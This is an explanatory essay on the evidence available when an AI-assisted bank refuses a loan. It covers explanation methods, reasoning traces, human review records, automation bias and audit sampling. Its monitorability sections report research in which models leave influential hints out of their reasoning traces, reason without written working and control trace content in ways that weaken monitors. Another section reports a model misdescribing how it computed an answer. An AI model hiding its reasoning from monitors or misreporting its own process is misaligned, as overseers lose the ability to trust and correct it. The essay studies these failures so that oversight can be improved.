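Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no single true reason for its output. This is right about claims to give "the main reason", but it does not apply to narrower claims such as "With one returned payment, the score would have been 588", which is either true or false. They also say that an examiner who can run the model should test it directly and ignore the bank's explanations. That is good advice for a regulator but not much help to the designer, who can't run the model and may have nothing except the explanation.

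The bank could also record the explanation method, its settings and the reference group in the system file in advance, then produce and store an explanation with every refusal. After a complaint, it could no longer try four methods and send the most convenient result. It could still have picked a method that generally suits it, so the bank should also record in the file why it chose that method.

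### Models that people can read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposed that people stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use readable ones instead. As Slack and colleagues summarise her objection, post-hoc explanations are not necessarily faithful to the model and present correlations instead of the original computation. A readable credit model, which needs no separate explanation method, might be a points table that starts everyone at 700 and subtracts 40 for each returned payment.

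Krishna and colleagues write that complex models are often more accurate than readable ones, but that the difference can be small for data in tables, such as loan applications. Lower accuracy is the usual objection to readable models. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest for explaining opaque models on data about home-equity credit. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead and reported that its accuracy was within about one percentage point of the best opaque models. Bordt and colleagues found that linear regression, one of the simplest statistical methods, performed about as well as a large set of decision trees on a diabetes dataset.

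Reading a model can also reveal faults that accuracy figures don't show. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues built a readable model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia about as well as the opaque models they tried. They could see that it treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Asthma patients had died less often because hospitals had given them more intensive care, so using the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered them.

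This evidence isn't conclusive for every lender. The FICO data had 23 inputs, while the designer's bank uses about two hundred, which gives a complex model more information to use. A one-percentage-point drop in accuracy would also mean about 1,000 more wrong predictions in every 100,000 applications. A bank that prefers an opaque model therefore needs to compare it with an interpretable one on its own data.

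Readable models have limits too. The formula 2a + b is about as readable as a model can be, yet the main reason given for its output changed with the reference group. People can see what a readable model computed and still disagree about which reasons to put in the letter. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate, though they knew of no research that had tested this in adversarial settings. Slack and colleagues cite work showing that bias is hard to detect even in a fully transparent model if its inputs are correlated, as postcode and ethnicity often are. Krishna and colleagues mention an experiment in which supposedly readable models made people worse at noticing and correcting the models' mistakes.

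### What a language model writes about its own answer

The bank has no readable substitute for the language model that summarized the designer's statements. Suppose again that the statements noted that the bank had reversed one of the returned payments, and that the summary left this out. The obvious step is to ask the model why it left out the reversal.

If the bank asked the model in March why its January summary left something out, the answer would be poor evidence. The bank can give the model the statements and the summary, but the model has no memory of writing the summary. It generates a plausible reason for the omission, much as another model would if given the same text. It might answer that it had concentrated on events that affected the balance, which sounds reasonable but may have had nothing to do with the omission.

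A model can wrongly describe how it reached an answer it has just given. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and then to describe how it had done so. It described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. When the researchers examined the network's internal calculations, they found that one part had estimated the sum while another had worked out the last digit.

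A *reasoning trace*, which researchers usually call a chain of thought, is better evidence than an explanation written after the answer, because it can influence the answer. The model writes the trace first, and each new word depends on the text so far. But for each word, the model also does a lot of calculation that never appears as text. A fact can therefore affect the answer without being in the trace, and the trace can contain steps that didn't affect the answer.

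Researchers can test for the first problem by adding a known influence to the prompt. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), another Anthropic team asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the change, so a faithful trace would have included it. The hint appeared in 25 percent of such traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent from DeepSeek's R1. The traces that omitted it were longer on average, so the omissions weren't simply due to brevity.

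Those models are now well out of date, but the design is still useful. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, extended it into a set of tests for OpenAI. A second model, the monitor, reads the trace and predicts something about the first model's behaviour. *Intervention* tests use planted influences, like the hints. *Process* tests check whether the trace reveals the steps needed for a task, such as the theorems used in a proof. *Outcome-property* tests check whether the monitor can predict a feature of the answer, such as whether it will be misleading.

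*Monitorability* is a lower standard than faithfulness. A trace can leave out most of the calculation and still reveal the one fact an investigator needs. If the model had written in January that a payment was reversed but that the summary should stay short, the bank would have good evidence that the model had registered the note. If the trace doesn't mention the note, the bank learns much less, because the model may have missed it or taken it into account without mentioning it.

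OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning traces can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than checking only its actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring traces alongside other safety methods, but warns that this misses some misbehaviour and might not remain useful.

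### Reasoning that no longer appears as text

Evidence from 2026 suggests this warning was justified. A trace is less useful if the model can solve the problem without writing out its working, or if it can control what it writes.

Early results on models' ability to control their reasoning traces were reassuring. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at following instructions about what their traces should contain. Larger models were somewhat better at it, but further training after the initial phase and longer thinking reduced models' control.

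OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, is less optimistic and predicts that traces will become less revealing as models grow more capable. It found that models can do more reasoning without writing it down if they are better at predicting ordinary text or if their architecture is changed in certain ways. It also found that a model can gain more control over its trace through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results, or through training on text that other models wrote. This appears to conflict with the March result, so the effect may depend on the kind of training.

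The same researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, and independent work supports that caution. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) ran six of Guan and colleagues' tests on 12 models. Whether models with more control over their traces were harder to monitor depended on the kind of control and on the test. One test planted stored information about a user that could influence the model's advice, which is similar to a supplier's hidden instructions influencing a bank's summary.

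The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models before release, reported in December that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated when it predicted the trend in *Loss of Oversight* in May.

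The institute's clearest figures come from maths problems that models had to solve without any written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student in maths competitions about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their traces, although they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. The researchers had told the models to leave the content out, so the result doesn't show how often models do so in ordinary use.

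Picking returned payments out of six months of statements probably takes much less reasoning than a 40-minute maths problem. A strong model could write the designer's summary with no reasoning trace, or with a short one that leaves out whatever mattered. A trace is most likely to contain the essential steps when the problem is too hard to solve without writing them down, and few of the bank's summaries are that hard.

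OpenAI's own tests also found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces contain less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. A revealing trace helps only if someone notices the relevant part. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes five successive conditions for monitoring to work, and even if the first four hold, a weak monitor can still miss the harm.

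Developers may be able to reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a model for traces that are informative about its own output. This training improved monitorability in all three tested models whose traces had become less revealing, for instance because earlier training had compressed them. It also made unsafe answers from ordinary models easier to predict. To be good evidence about a single decision, though, a trace also needs to give a reason for the output. A trace that read "the summary will list two returned payments" would predict the output perfectly without giving a reason for it.

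### Traces that the supplier withholds

The bank may never see the full trace. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveyed suppliers' documentation, found that OpenAI gives customers a summary of the reasoning and the number of tokens it used, but not the full text. Anthropic can return the full trace or a model-written summary, but by default it returns neither for some of its most capable models.

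Summarizing a reasoning trace adds another step that can go wrong. If the summary doesn't mention the reversed payment, the original trace may have omitted it, or the software that shortened the trace may have. The bank can tell from the token count that a three-sentence summary of 4,000 tokens of reasoning leaves out a lot, but it can't tell what.

The bank should therefore log whatever the supplier returns and record whether it is a full trace, a summary or nothing. It should also check the default setting, because if that setting returns no traces and no developer changes it, the bank might find out only after a complaint. If the supplier keeps the originals, the contract should also give the bank access to them.

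### Testing a suspected cause

Even without a trace, the bank can investigate an omission by changing the statements and rerunning the request many times. Suppose the note about the reversal was on a separate page from the payment, and the model mentions it in only 2 of 100 runs. The bank moves the note next to the payment, changes nothing else, and the model now mentions it in 71 of 100. The note's position clearly affects whether the model includes it in the summary. If the supplier still runs the January version with the same hidden instructions, this result is much better evidence about the omission than anything the model writes about itself, though it gives only a probability for the single run on 12 January.

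Researchers with access to the weights can run similar experiments inside the network, as part of *interpretability*, the study of how models work internally. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's researchers prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity that represented Texas. When they replaced it with activity that represented California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. This change in the answer is strong evidence that the model had used Texas as an intermediate step.

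The same kind of experiment could test whether the model had represented the reversal of the designer's payment. Researchers could look for activity that represented "reversed" and amplify it. If the note then appeared in the summary, they would have found a point where the information had lost its influence.

Giving a complete account of an output is much harder. The Anthropic team reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the method captured only part of the computation. A prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of human work. Six months of bank statements contain thousands of words, and a full account of the half-page summary would have to cover hundreds of separate word choices. Newer tools may do better than those of 2025, but leading developers still depend heavily on written traces. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI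 was not using other techniques that look inside the model, although it was investing more in alternatives.

Interpretability is therefore most useful as evidence when somebody already suspects a particular cause. For a hosted model, the supplier would normally have to do the analysis, and it has a stake in the result.

### Contesting a decision with an imperfect explanation

An explanation doesn't have to be complete to help somebody challenge a decision. If the bank's letter lists "returned payments", the designer, who knows that one of them was the bank's mistake, can demand a correction. It hardly matters whether returned payments were the first reason or the third. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that the purpose of explanations is to help people understand, contest and change decisions, and that counterfactual explanations can do this without revealing the model's internal workings.

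Bordt and colleagues reply that a false explanation doesn't help with this and may even make a decision harder to contest. For example, if the lender in the experiment by Slack and colleagues refused an applicant because of gender, the applicant would be told that loan payments were too high a share of income. The applicant would check the figure, find it correct and probably give up.

Both arguments are sound, but they concern different complaints. Explanations are most useful for catching wrong data, because the applicant often knows the facts better than the bank does. They are much less useful for detecting discrimination, because one applicant can't see how the model treats everyone else. That requires tests on many applications, and a regulator should not skip them just because the bank gives applicants a list of reasons.

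A written explanation also commits the bank to a claim that others can check later. If the letter gives "time in business" as the principal reason, and a re-run shows that changing it moves the score by two points while removing the returned payments moves it by 41, the bank has to explain the discrepancy. Others can check the claim only if the letter is specific, because nobody can disprove a reason as vague as "a combination of factors".

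For the language model, the bank can give the designer the summary itself, which is better than an explanation. The designer doesn't need to know why the model left out the reversed payment to see that it did. Anyone could find the omission in a few minutes by comparing the summary with the statements.

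## Recording human review and sign-off

The log shows that the underwriter clicked "refuse" on the loan at 10:41, but not whether they compared the summary with the statements first.

### What a record of review needs

The times in the log are easy to misread. The summary was ready at 10:03, but the underwriter may have spent most of the next 38 minutes on other applications or at lunch. An investigator needs more detailed entries, like the invented examples in this table.

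| Evidence | Entry for the designer's loan | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Information shown | Score and summary on the screen; a link to the statements, which nobody opened | Whether the underwriter read the screen |
| Time spent | File open and in use for three minutes | Whether the underwriter was thinking about the loan |
| Changes made | None | Whether the underwriter looked for anything to correct |
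| Reasons | "Two returned payments, irregular income" | Whether the underwriter checked this or copied it from the summary |
| Authority | May approve loans up to 20,000 euros despite a low score | Whether managers discourage such approvals |
| Training | Course on the scoring model, November | Whether the underwriter can recognise a faulty summary |

It is generally easier to show that a proper review didn't happen than that one did. The unopened link is the best evidence here, because an underwriter who never opened the statements probably didn't check the summary against them. An opened link would prove much less, since people often open documents without reading them.

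Written reasons are more useful if they are specific. An investigator can check "Returned payment on 14 October, page 2 of the statement", and if the summary left out the page number, the underwriter couldn't have copied it from there. The bank should ask for a reason whether the underwriter agrees with the system or overrides it, because if only overrides need a reason, agreeing becomes the quickest way to finish a case.

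A reviewer needs time as well as authority to intervene. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) explains that an ordinary action log can't show whether a person was able to intervene, because it doesn't record their authority or how long they had. If the bank's software sends refusals automatically at 10:45, an underwriter who receives the file at 10:44 has almost no chance to stop them. A reviewer's authority and training also affect whether their review counts as genuine human involvement under European data protection law.

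### Cigna's PxDx system

The American health insurer Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, needed in 2021. A Cigna medical director signed the denial letter, which called the test medically unnecessary. An outside reviewer later found the test justified, and Cigna paid. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the same medical director had denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month.

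Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It compared each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it appropriate, and flagged mismatches. According to former employees, doctors then signed the denials in batches without seeing patients' records. One former employee said that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds.

Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

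Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The company said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and it denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them.

Even if nobody timed the reviews, the number of denials limits how long they can have taken. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Working on nothing else for eight hours every weekday, the director would have had less than ten seconds for each. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. The company collected these figures to manage its staff, and they later became evidence about the quality of the staff's work.

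An average review time can't show how long a doctor spent on a particular claim. The time needed also depends on what the review is for. A few seconds might be enough to confirm that two codes don't match, which the computer has already done, but not to read a patient's file and make a medical judgement.

Patients sued Cigna in California, and Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case. When deciding such a request, a judge generally has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. On that basis, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. Under the health plans, a medical director was to decide what was medically necessary. The court held that Cigna couldn't reasonably read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the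 button". It also reasoned that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

Cigna's own records helped it against three of the six plaintiffs. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that no such letters existed for these three. They had no evidence to the contrary, so the court dismissed their claims about the use of PxDx. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that other insurers have also denied using an algorithm on a plaintiff's claim, and that proving otherwise can be difficult. A record of which process handled a claim can therefore matter as much as a record of the review.

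The court also dismissed all the plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to decide whether some high-volume, low-cost services were medically necessary. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. A log of what appeared on the directors' screens could help test that account.

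No court had ruled on the accuracy of the figure by late August 2026. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and witnesses were giving evidence. The two sides proposed a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs to apply to represent a wider group of patients. The existing schedule set the trial for the end of November 2027.

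### How often people accept wrong advice

Even a reviewer with enough time may show *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine while discounting contradictory information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the software's design and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could change their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38 (about 7 percent of all assessments). Time pressure didn't make these harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

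The 7 percent probably understates the danger of wrong advice, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right. An older study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, looked at wrong advice separately. In that study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

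Training in AI doesn't reliably prevent people from accepting its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared doctors who received some wrong advice from a language model with doctors who received only correct advice. According to the newsletter writer Patel, doctors who received only correct advice scored 84.9 percent, and the others scored 14 percentage points lower. Patel attributes the gap to using AI, but both groups had AI advice, so the gap measures the effect of the wrong advice.

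People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy with members of the public. The rate of automation bias was 9.0 percent among cadets (143 cases) and 3.9 percent among the public (20 cases). Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice.

These results don't transfer easily to a bank. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The evidence of bias was much weaker where experts did tasks like those in their own jobs. Underwriters are experts in their work, but they do it all day under time limits, which few experiments reproduce. Burmeister, Kettemann and Schulz (2025), who studied human involvement in consumer lending, write that there is little empirical evidence on how such decisions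 work in practice.

The most relevant experiment for the bank involved about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) reports that they were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. An earlier summary (EU Policy Lab, 2024) reports that they largely ignored the advice. Both findings can be true, since people can ignore both kinds of advice equally often. Participants' own biases also influenced their decisions, so a reviewer who often overrides the AI isn't necessarily correcting it.

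### Testing whether reviewers catch mistakes

The easiest test is the *override rate*, the share of the system's recommendations that reviewers reject. Suppose the bank's system recommends refusing 1,000 applications and is wrong about 30. The table compares careful underwriters with underwriters who override at random.

| | Wrong recommendations overridden (of 30) | Right recommendations overridden (of 970) | Override rate |
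|---|---|---|---|
| Careful underwriters | 27 | 5 | 3.2% |
| Underwriters who override at random | 1 | 31 | 3.2% |

The override rate can't distinguish the two groups. A rate near zero is just as ambiguous, because it could mean that the model is very good or that nobody is checking it. If managers set a target, staff can meet it by overriding a few cases at random. The figures in the first two columns are much more informative, but the bank rarely has them. It can't observe, for example, whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

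The bank can avoid this problem with *planted errors*. It might give underwriters a summary listing a returned payment that doesn't appear in the statements, and count how often they notice. Since the bank created the error, it knows the right answer. It must stop these cases before a real customer receives a refusal.

Planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are if the errors are obvious or staff warn each other. Frequent errors may also make reviewers more suspicious than they would be in normal work. In the mammogram study, 12 of 40 cases contained an error, whereas a real system might be wrong once in a hundred cases. Using fewer errors makes the test more realistic but less precise. If underwriters catch nine of ten planted errors, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 percent to nearly 100 percent. The test also covers only the kinds of error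 its designers thought to include.

In a *blind second review*, another underwriter decides the same application from the original documents, without seeing the first decision or the AI's score and summary. Suppose the first underwriters approved 4 of 100 referred applications and the second group approved 22. The score and summary probably influenced the first group strongly. But the gap doesn't show that the first group was wrong, because the score may contain useful information that the second group lacked.

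Experienced underwriters also disagree with each other, so the bank should have two people review some applications blind and measure how often they differ. Two reviewers can also agree and both be wrong, since they may share a prejudice or rely on the same faulty bank record. If the second underwriter works from the AI's summary, the review isn't independent of the summary's mistakes.

Appeals are a poor substitute for these tests. Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial, according to ProPublica, so a small number of successful appeals would be weak evidence about the other denials.

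### The interaction-trace gap

Most logging software records what the model did, but *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026) points out that common tools omit the user's situation and what the user did with the answer. It proposes a format that stores the user's assessment with the request and response.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes a broader argument. It holds that many serious failures come from confused roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which logs of inputs, outputs and errors don't reveal. It calls this the *interaction-trace gap* and proposes a minimum record with six kinds of entry. In the designer's case, they might look like this:

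- **Authority transitions:** The power to decide passed from the software to the underwriter when the score fell below 600.
- **Declared and observed role:** The bank describes the summary as an aid, but underwriters use it in place of the statements.
- **Oversight checkpoints:** The underwriter could have stopped the refusal at 10:41.
- **Repair episodes:** Somebody noticed a mistake in the summary and corrected it, or nobody did.
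- **Grounding signals:** The underwriter and the language model were working from the same version of the statements.
- **Final decision ownership:** The underwriter, and not the model's supplier, answers for the refusal.

The comparison between declared and observed roles is the most valuable of these. If underwriters open the statements in only 3 percent of refusals, the summary is in effect their only source, regardless of the bank's policy. But software can't fill in this entry for a single loan, because the pattern appears only over many cases.

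The paper also argues that, for high-risk uses, ordinary logs don't satisfy Article 12 of the AI Act. This is doubtful, since the article doesn't list these contents for credit scoring. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) also stresses that logging is a separate duty from human oversight under Article 14. The argument is stronger as advice about evidence than as a reading of the law, but it rests on an invented hiring process and one public dispute over an airline's chatbot, so it doesn't show how well the six entries would work in a real organisation.

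Existing security advice has the same gap. *Agentic process evidence* quotes a standard from OWASP, a software security non-profit, that recommends logging the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome for critical actions. A log could include all four even if a doctor had signed 50 denials in ten seconds.

Recording more about reviewers takes some work. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that needed about 32 person-hours to install a logging tool for its AI software. The tool identified the customer organisation but not the individual user. Recording individual reviewers would have meant changing the login system and might have conflicted with data protection.

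Staff also have good reason to worry about surveillance. Cigna's scorecards show how easily a record of reviews can become a measure of speed. If the bank used viewing times to rank underwriters, some would leave files open to look thorough and others would hurry, which would also make viewing times weaker evidence. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends limits on purpose, access and retention, and a way to extract only the evidence a dispute requires.

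The six entries are worth keeping for refusals and other decisions that can seriously harm someone, but they don't justify recording every mouse movement. For most loans, the bank needs to record only which documents the underwriter opened, the approximate time spent in the file, any changes and a specific reason. It can study patterns without names, and look up an individual underwriter only when investigating a complaint or suspected failure.

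### Statements by senior managers

A senior manager can sign a statement about the review process as a whole. It is better for the statement to give a period and results that an outside accountant could test, such as that underwriters opened the bank statements in 96 percent of refusals between January and March and caught 41 of 50 planted errors. A statement like "Our underwriters exercise meaningful oversight" is too vague to disprove.

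The force of a signature depends heavily on what happens if the statement is false. On Connecticut's form for insurers, officers certify their company's use of AI only to the best of their "knowledge and belief", so an officer who never asked how staff review claims could sign it honestly.

American law on company accounts is stricter. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies must certify that they have evaluated certain internal controls, so they can't simply avoid finding out about problems. An executive who wilfully certifies a financial report knowing that it breaks the rules can face up to 20 years in prison. These certificates cover financial reporting, so a poor review of one loan would rarely affect them.

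British regulators can act against a senior bank manager who has signed nothing false, if the bank breaks a rule in an area the manager runs and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A manager who learns that reviewers missed many planted errors therefore has a strong reason to respond and to record the response.

### Signed facts before an agent acts

When an AI agent acts without a human reviewer, other institutions could confirm the facts it relies on. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) bases this idea on existing practice. For example, a doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a valid registration and a check for dangerous interactions, but nobody monitors the doctor's thoughts.

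Suppose the bank let an agent refuse loans. Under Salfeld-Nebgen's design, it would work like this:

1. The agent tells a central program, the hub, that it wants to refuse the designer's application. The hub issues a random identifier for this action and lists the facts it needs.
2. The agent collects a signed statement of each fact. For example, the system that holds the designer's account signs the number of returned payments, and the credit bureau signs its report. Each signature also covers the identifier and an expiry time.
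3. The hub checks that every statement is present, genuine, current and tied to this application. It then applies fixed rules, and blocks the action unless they permit it.
4. If the rules permit the refusal, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. It records the decision and the evidence in a tamper-evident log.

The agent can't forge a record of a returned payment, because it doesn't have the account system's signing key. It can't reuse another applicant's credit report either, because the identifier wouldn't match. The design relies on these checks, which an outsider can repeat later. It doesn't penalize false statements, so the bank's contract with the credit bureau should state who pays if the bureau signs incorrect data.

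Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that, as with any signed record, the hub can verify who signed a fact but not whether it is true. A fact can also change between the signature and the action, although a short expiry time reduces this risk. Collecting the statements takes time and may not be worthwhile for routine actions. The published software is a proof of concept, so it gives little evidence of how the design would perform in a bank.

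The design can also require human approval, but its reliability then depends on the quality of the review. In one of Salfeld-Nebgen's examples, an agent may release new software only if the code-review system confirms at least two approvals. Two colleagues who clicked "approve" without reading the code would satisfy that rule. A bank that used the design for loans should therefore require signed facts about the review, for example that an authorised underwriter opened the statements and gave a specific reason.

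## How auditors test the evidence

The bank can log whether an underwriter opened the statements and gave a specific reason, but outsiders must still rely on the bank's claim that underwriters generally do both. An auditor can check that claim for them, within limits.

### An attestation engagement on the loan system

The accounting firm starts with management's claim that an underwriter reviewed every refusal in the first quarter. Suppose there were 2,000 refusals, all of applications that scored below 600.

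The firm needs *criteria* for judging the claim. ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and readers of the report must be able to see them. The difficult word in this claim is "reviewed". If the bank defined a review as a click on "refuse", the claim would be true even if underwriters clicked 50 times in ten seconds. A better definition would require that, before the refusal goes out, an underwriter with authority to approve the loan opens the statements and writes a reason that refers to them. If the criteria are unsuitable, the firm should turn the job down.

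Before relying on the bank's records, the firm finds out how the bank produces them. It might follow one application through the system, check who can edit the log, and open a set of statements to see whether the software correctly records that they were opened. It also looks for evidence from outside the lending team, such as a list of refusal letters from the company that prints them.

The firm then picks refusals at random and compares each with the criteria. The designer's case would fail, because the log shows that nobody opened the link to the statements. But a sample of 59 refusals out of 2,000 has only a 3 percent chance of including that case.

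Finally, the firm gives its opinion. If underwriters skipped the statements in only one regional office, the firm could give a *qualified* opinion, which accepts the claim except for that office. If they skipped them everywhere, the firm would give an *adverse* opinion. If the bank had lost its February logs and the firm could find no substitute, the firm might *disclaim* an opinion.

Even in a clean opinion, the auditor concludes only that the claim is correct "in all material respects", so there may be a few exceptions even when management claims that underwriters reviewed "every" refusal. Management would do better to claim that underwriters reviewed at least 99 percent of refusals, so that readers know how many exceptions are allowed.

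### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors can check the same claim thoroughly or fairly lightly. American attestation standards call the thorough check an *examination* and the lighter one a *review*. These correspond to reasonable and limited assurance under ISAE 3000.

| | Reasonable assurance (US: examination) | Limited assurance (US: review) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work on the bank's claim | Test the logging software, sample refusals and compare them with original documents | Interview managers, compare monthly totals and follow up anything odd |
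| Form of the conclusion | In the firm's opinion, the claim is correct in all material respects | Nothing came to the firm's attention to suggest that the claim is materially wrong |
| Main risk for a reader | The sample missed the failures | The firm did little that would have revealed them |

The amount of work behind a limited-assurance report varies a lot, so it helps to read the firm's summary of what it did. Neither limited nor reasonable assurance corresponds to a fixed percentage of certainty.

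A firm can also perform *agreed-upon procedures*, in which it runs specified tests and reports the results without giving a conclusion. This provides no assurance, but it could be more useful to the designer's lawyer than a clean opinion, because a finding such as "In 4 of 59 files, nobody had opened the statements" is easy to use in an argument.

The language model's supplier may offer the bank a SOC 2 report, which comes from a common American examination of a service provider's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. A *type 1* report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a *type 2* report also covers whether they worked over a period. Either report could help the bank decide whether to trust the supplier with customers' statements, but the examination would not normally test whether the summaries are accurate.

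### Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001

Suppliers also advertise certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and processes for developing or using AI. A certification body checks the documents, then visits to see whether staff follow them. Certificates usually last three years, with a shorter check each year.

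The standard lists possible controls, including one on event logs, and the organisation has to justify which it applies. The certificate's scope may be just one department or product. A bank should ask for the scope and the list of controls, because the certificate may include little detail about either.

An auditor might open a few loan files during the visit to see whether the bank follows its own process. But the certificate concerns the process, so the bank could hold a valid one and still have refused the designer because of a payment it had returned by mistake. An attestation engagement comes closer to individual decisions because the firm can test a claim about refusals in a particular period, although its opinion doesn't cover each refusal separately.

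### How many refusals to test

Suppose 5 percent of refusals had no proper review. A refusal picked at random would then have a 95 percent chance of having been properly reviewed, and the chance that all 59 refusals in a random sample had been would be 0.95^59, or 4.8 percent. If the firm tests 59 random refusals and finds no failures, it can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 percent.

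For any failure rate p, the firm needs the smallest n for which:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

| Failure rate the firm wants to rule out | Random cases needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Dividing three by the number of clean cases gives roughly the highest failure rate that the sample leaves plausible. Accounting firms often test about 25 cases of a routine control, and 25 clean cases leave a failure rate of up to 11 percent plausible.

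The number of refusals hardly affects the first two rows. A bank with 2,000 refusals and one with two million both need about 59 cases to rule out a 5 percent failure rate. For rare failures, the bank in this example has too few refusals to sample, so the firm would have to test all 2,000. Software can do this for simple criteria, such as whether the log shows that someone opened the statements before refusing. A person still has to judge whether the written reason matches the statements, so that check still requires sampling.

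If an auditor finds one failure in 59 cases, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 7.8 percent. A firm that wants to allow for one failure and still rule out a rate of 5 percent needs 93 cases, and it should decide this beforehand. If it kept adding cases until the result looked acceptable, the 95 percent confidence level would no longer be correct.

The figure also applies only to refusals as a whole. If six of the 59 applicants were freelancers and all six cases were clean, the failure rate for freelancers could still plausibly be as high as 39 percent. The overall result therefore offers little assurance to a designer with an irregular income.

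The calculation also assumes that the firm recognises every failure it looks at. If an underwriter opened the statements without reading them, the log would look fine. If the firm notices only half of all failures, 59 clean cases rule out only failure rates above about 10 percent, instead of 5.

### Sampling from an incomplete log

Missing records are a worse problem, because a larger sample doesn't help. Suppose a software fault sent 100 of the 2,000 refusals automatically, without an underwriter, and the log contains only the other 1,900. The true failure rate is 5 percent, but the firm wouldn't find a failure whether it tested 59 entries from the log, 299, or all 1,900. Its calculation would be correct only for the refusals in the log.

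The firm therefore also has to check from the letters back to the log. It can pick letters at random from the printing company's list and look for each one in the log. If 5 percent of the letters aren't there, a sample of 59 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing letter. Comparing the totals would be even quicker, since 2,000 letters and 1,900 log entries would mean that at least one of the records is wrong.

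This fails if the second list has the same gap. If the faulty software sent its refusals through the bank's app, the printing company never saw them. In that case, the firm could start from all applications received and subtract the loans granted, the withdrawals and the cases still open. Any remaining application should have a refusal in the log.

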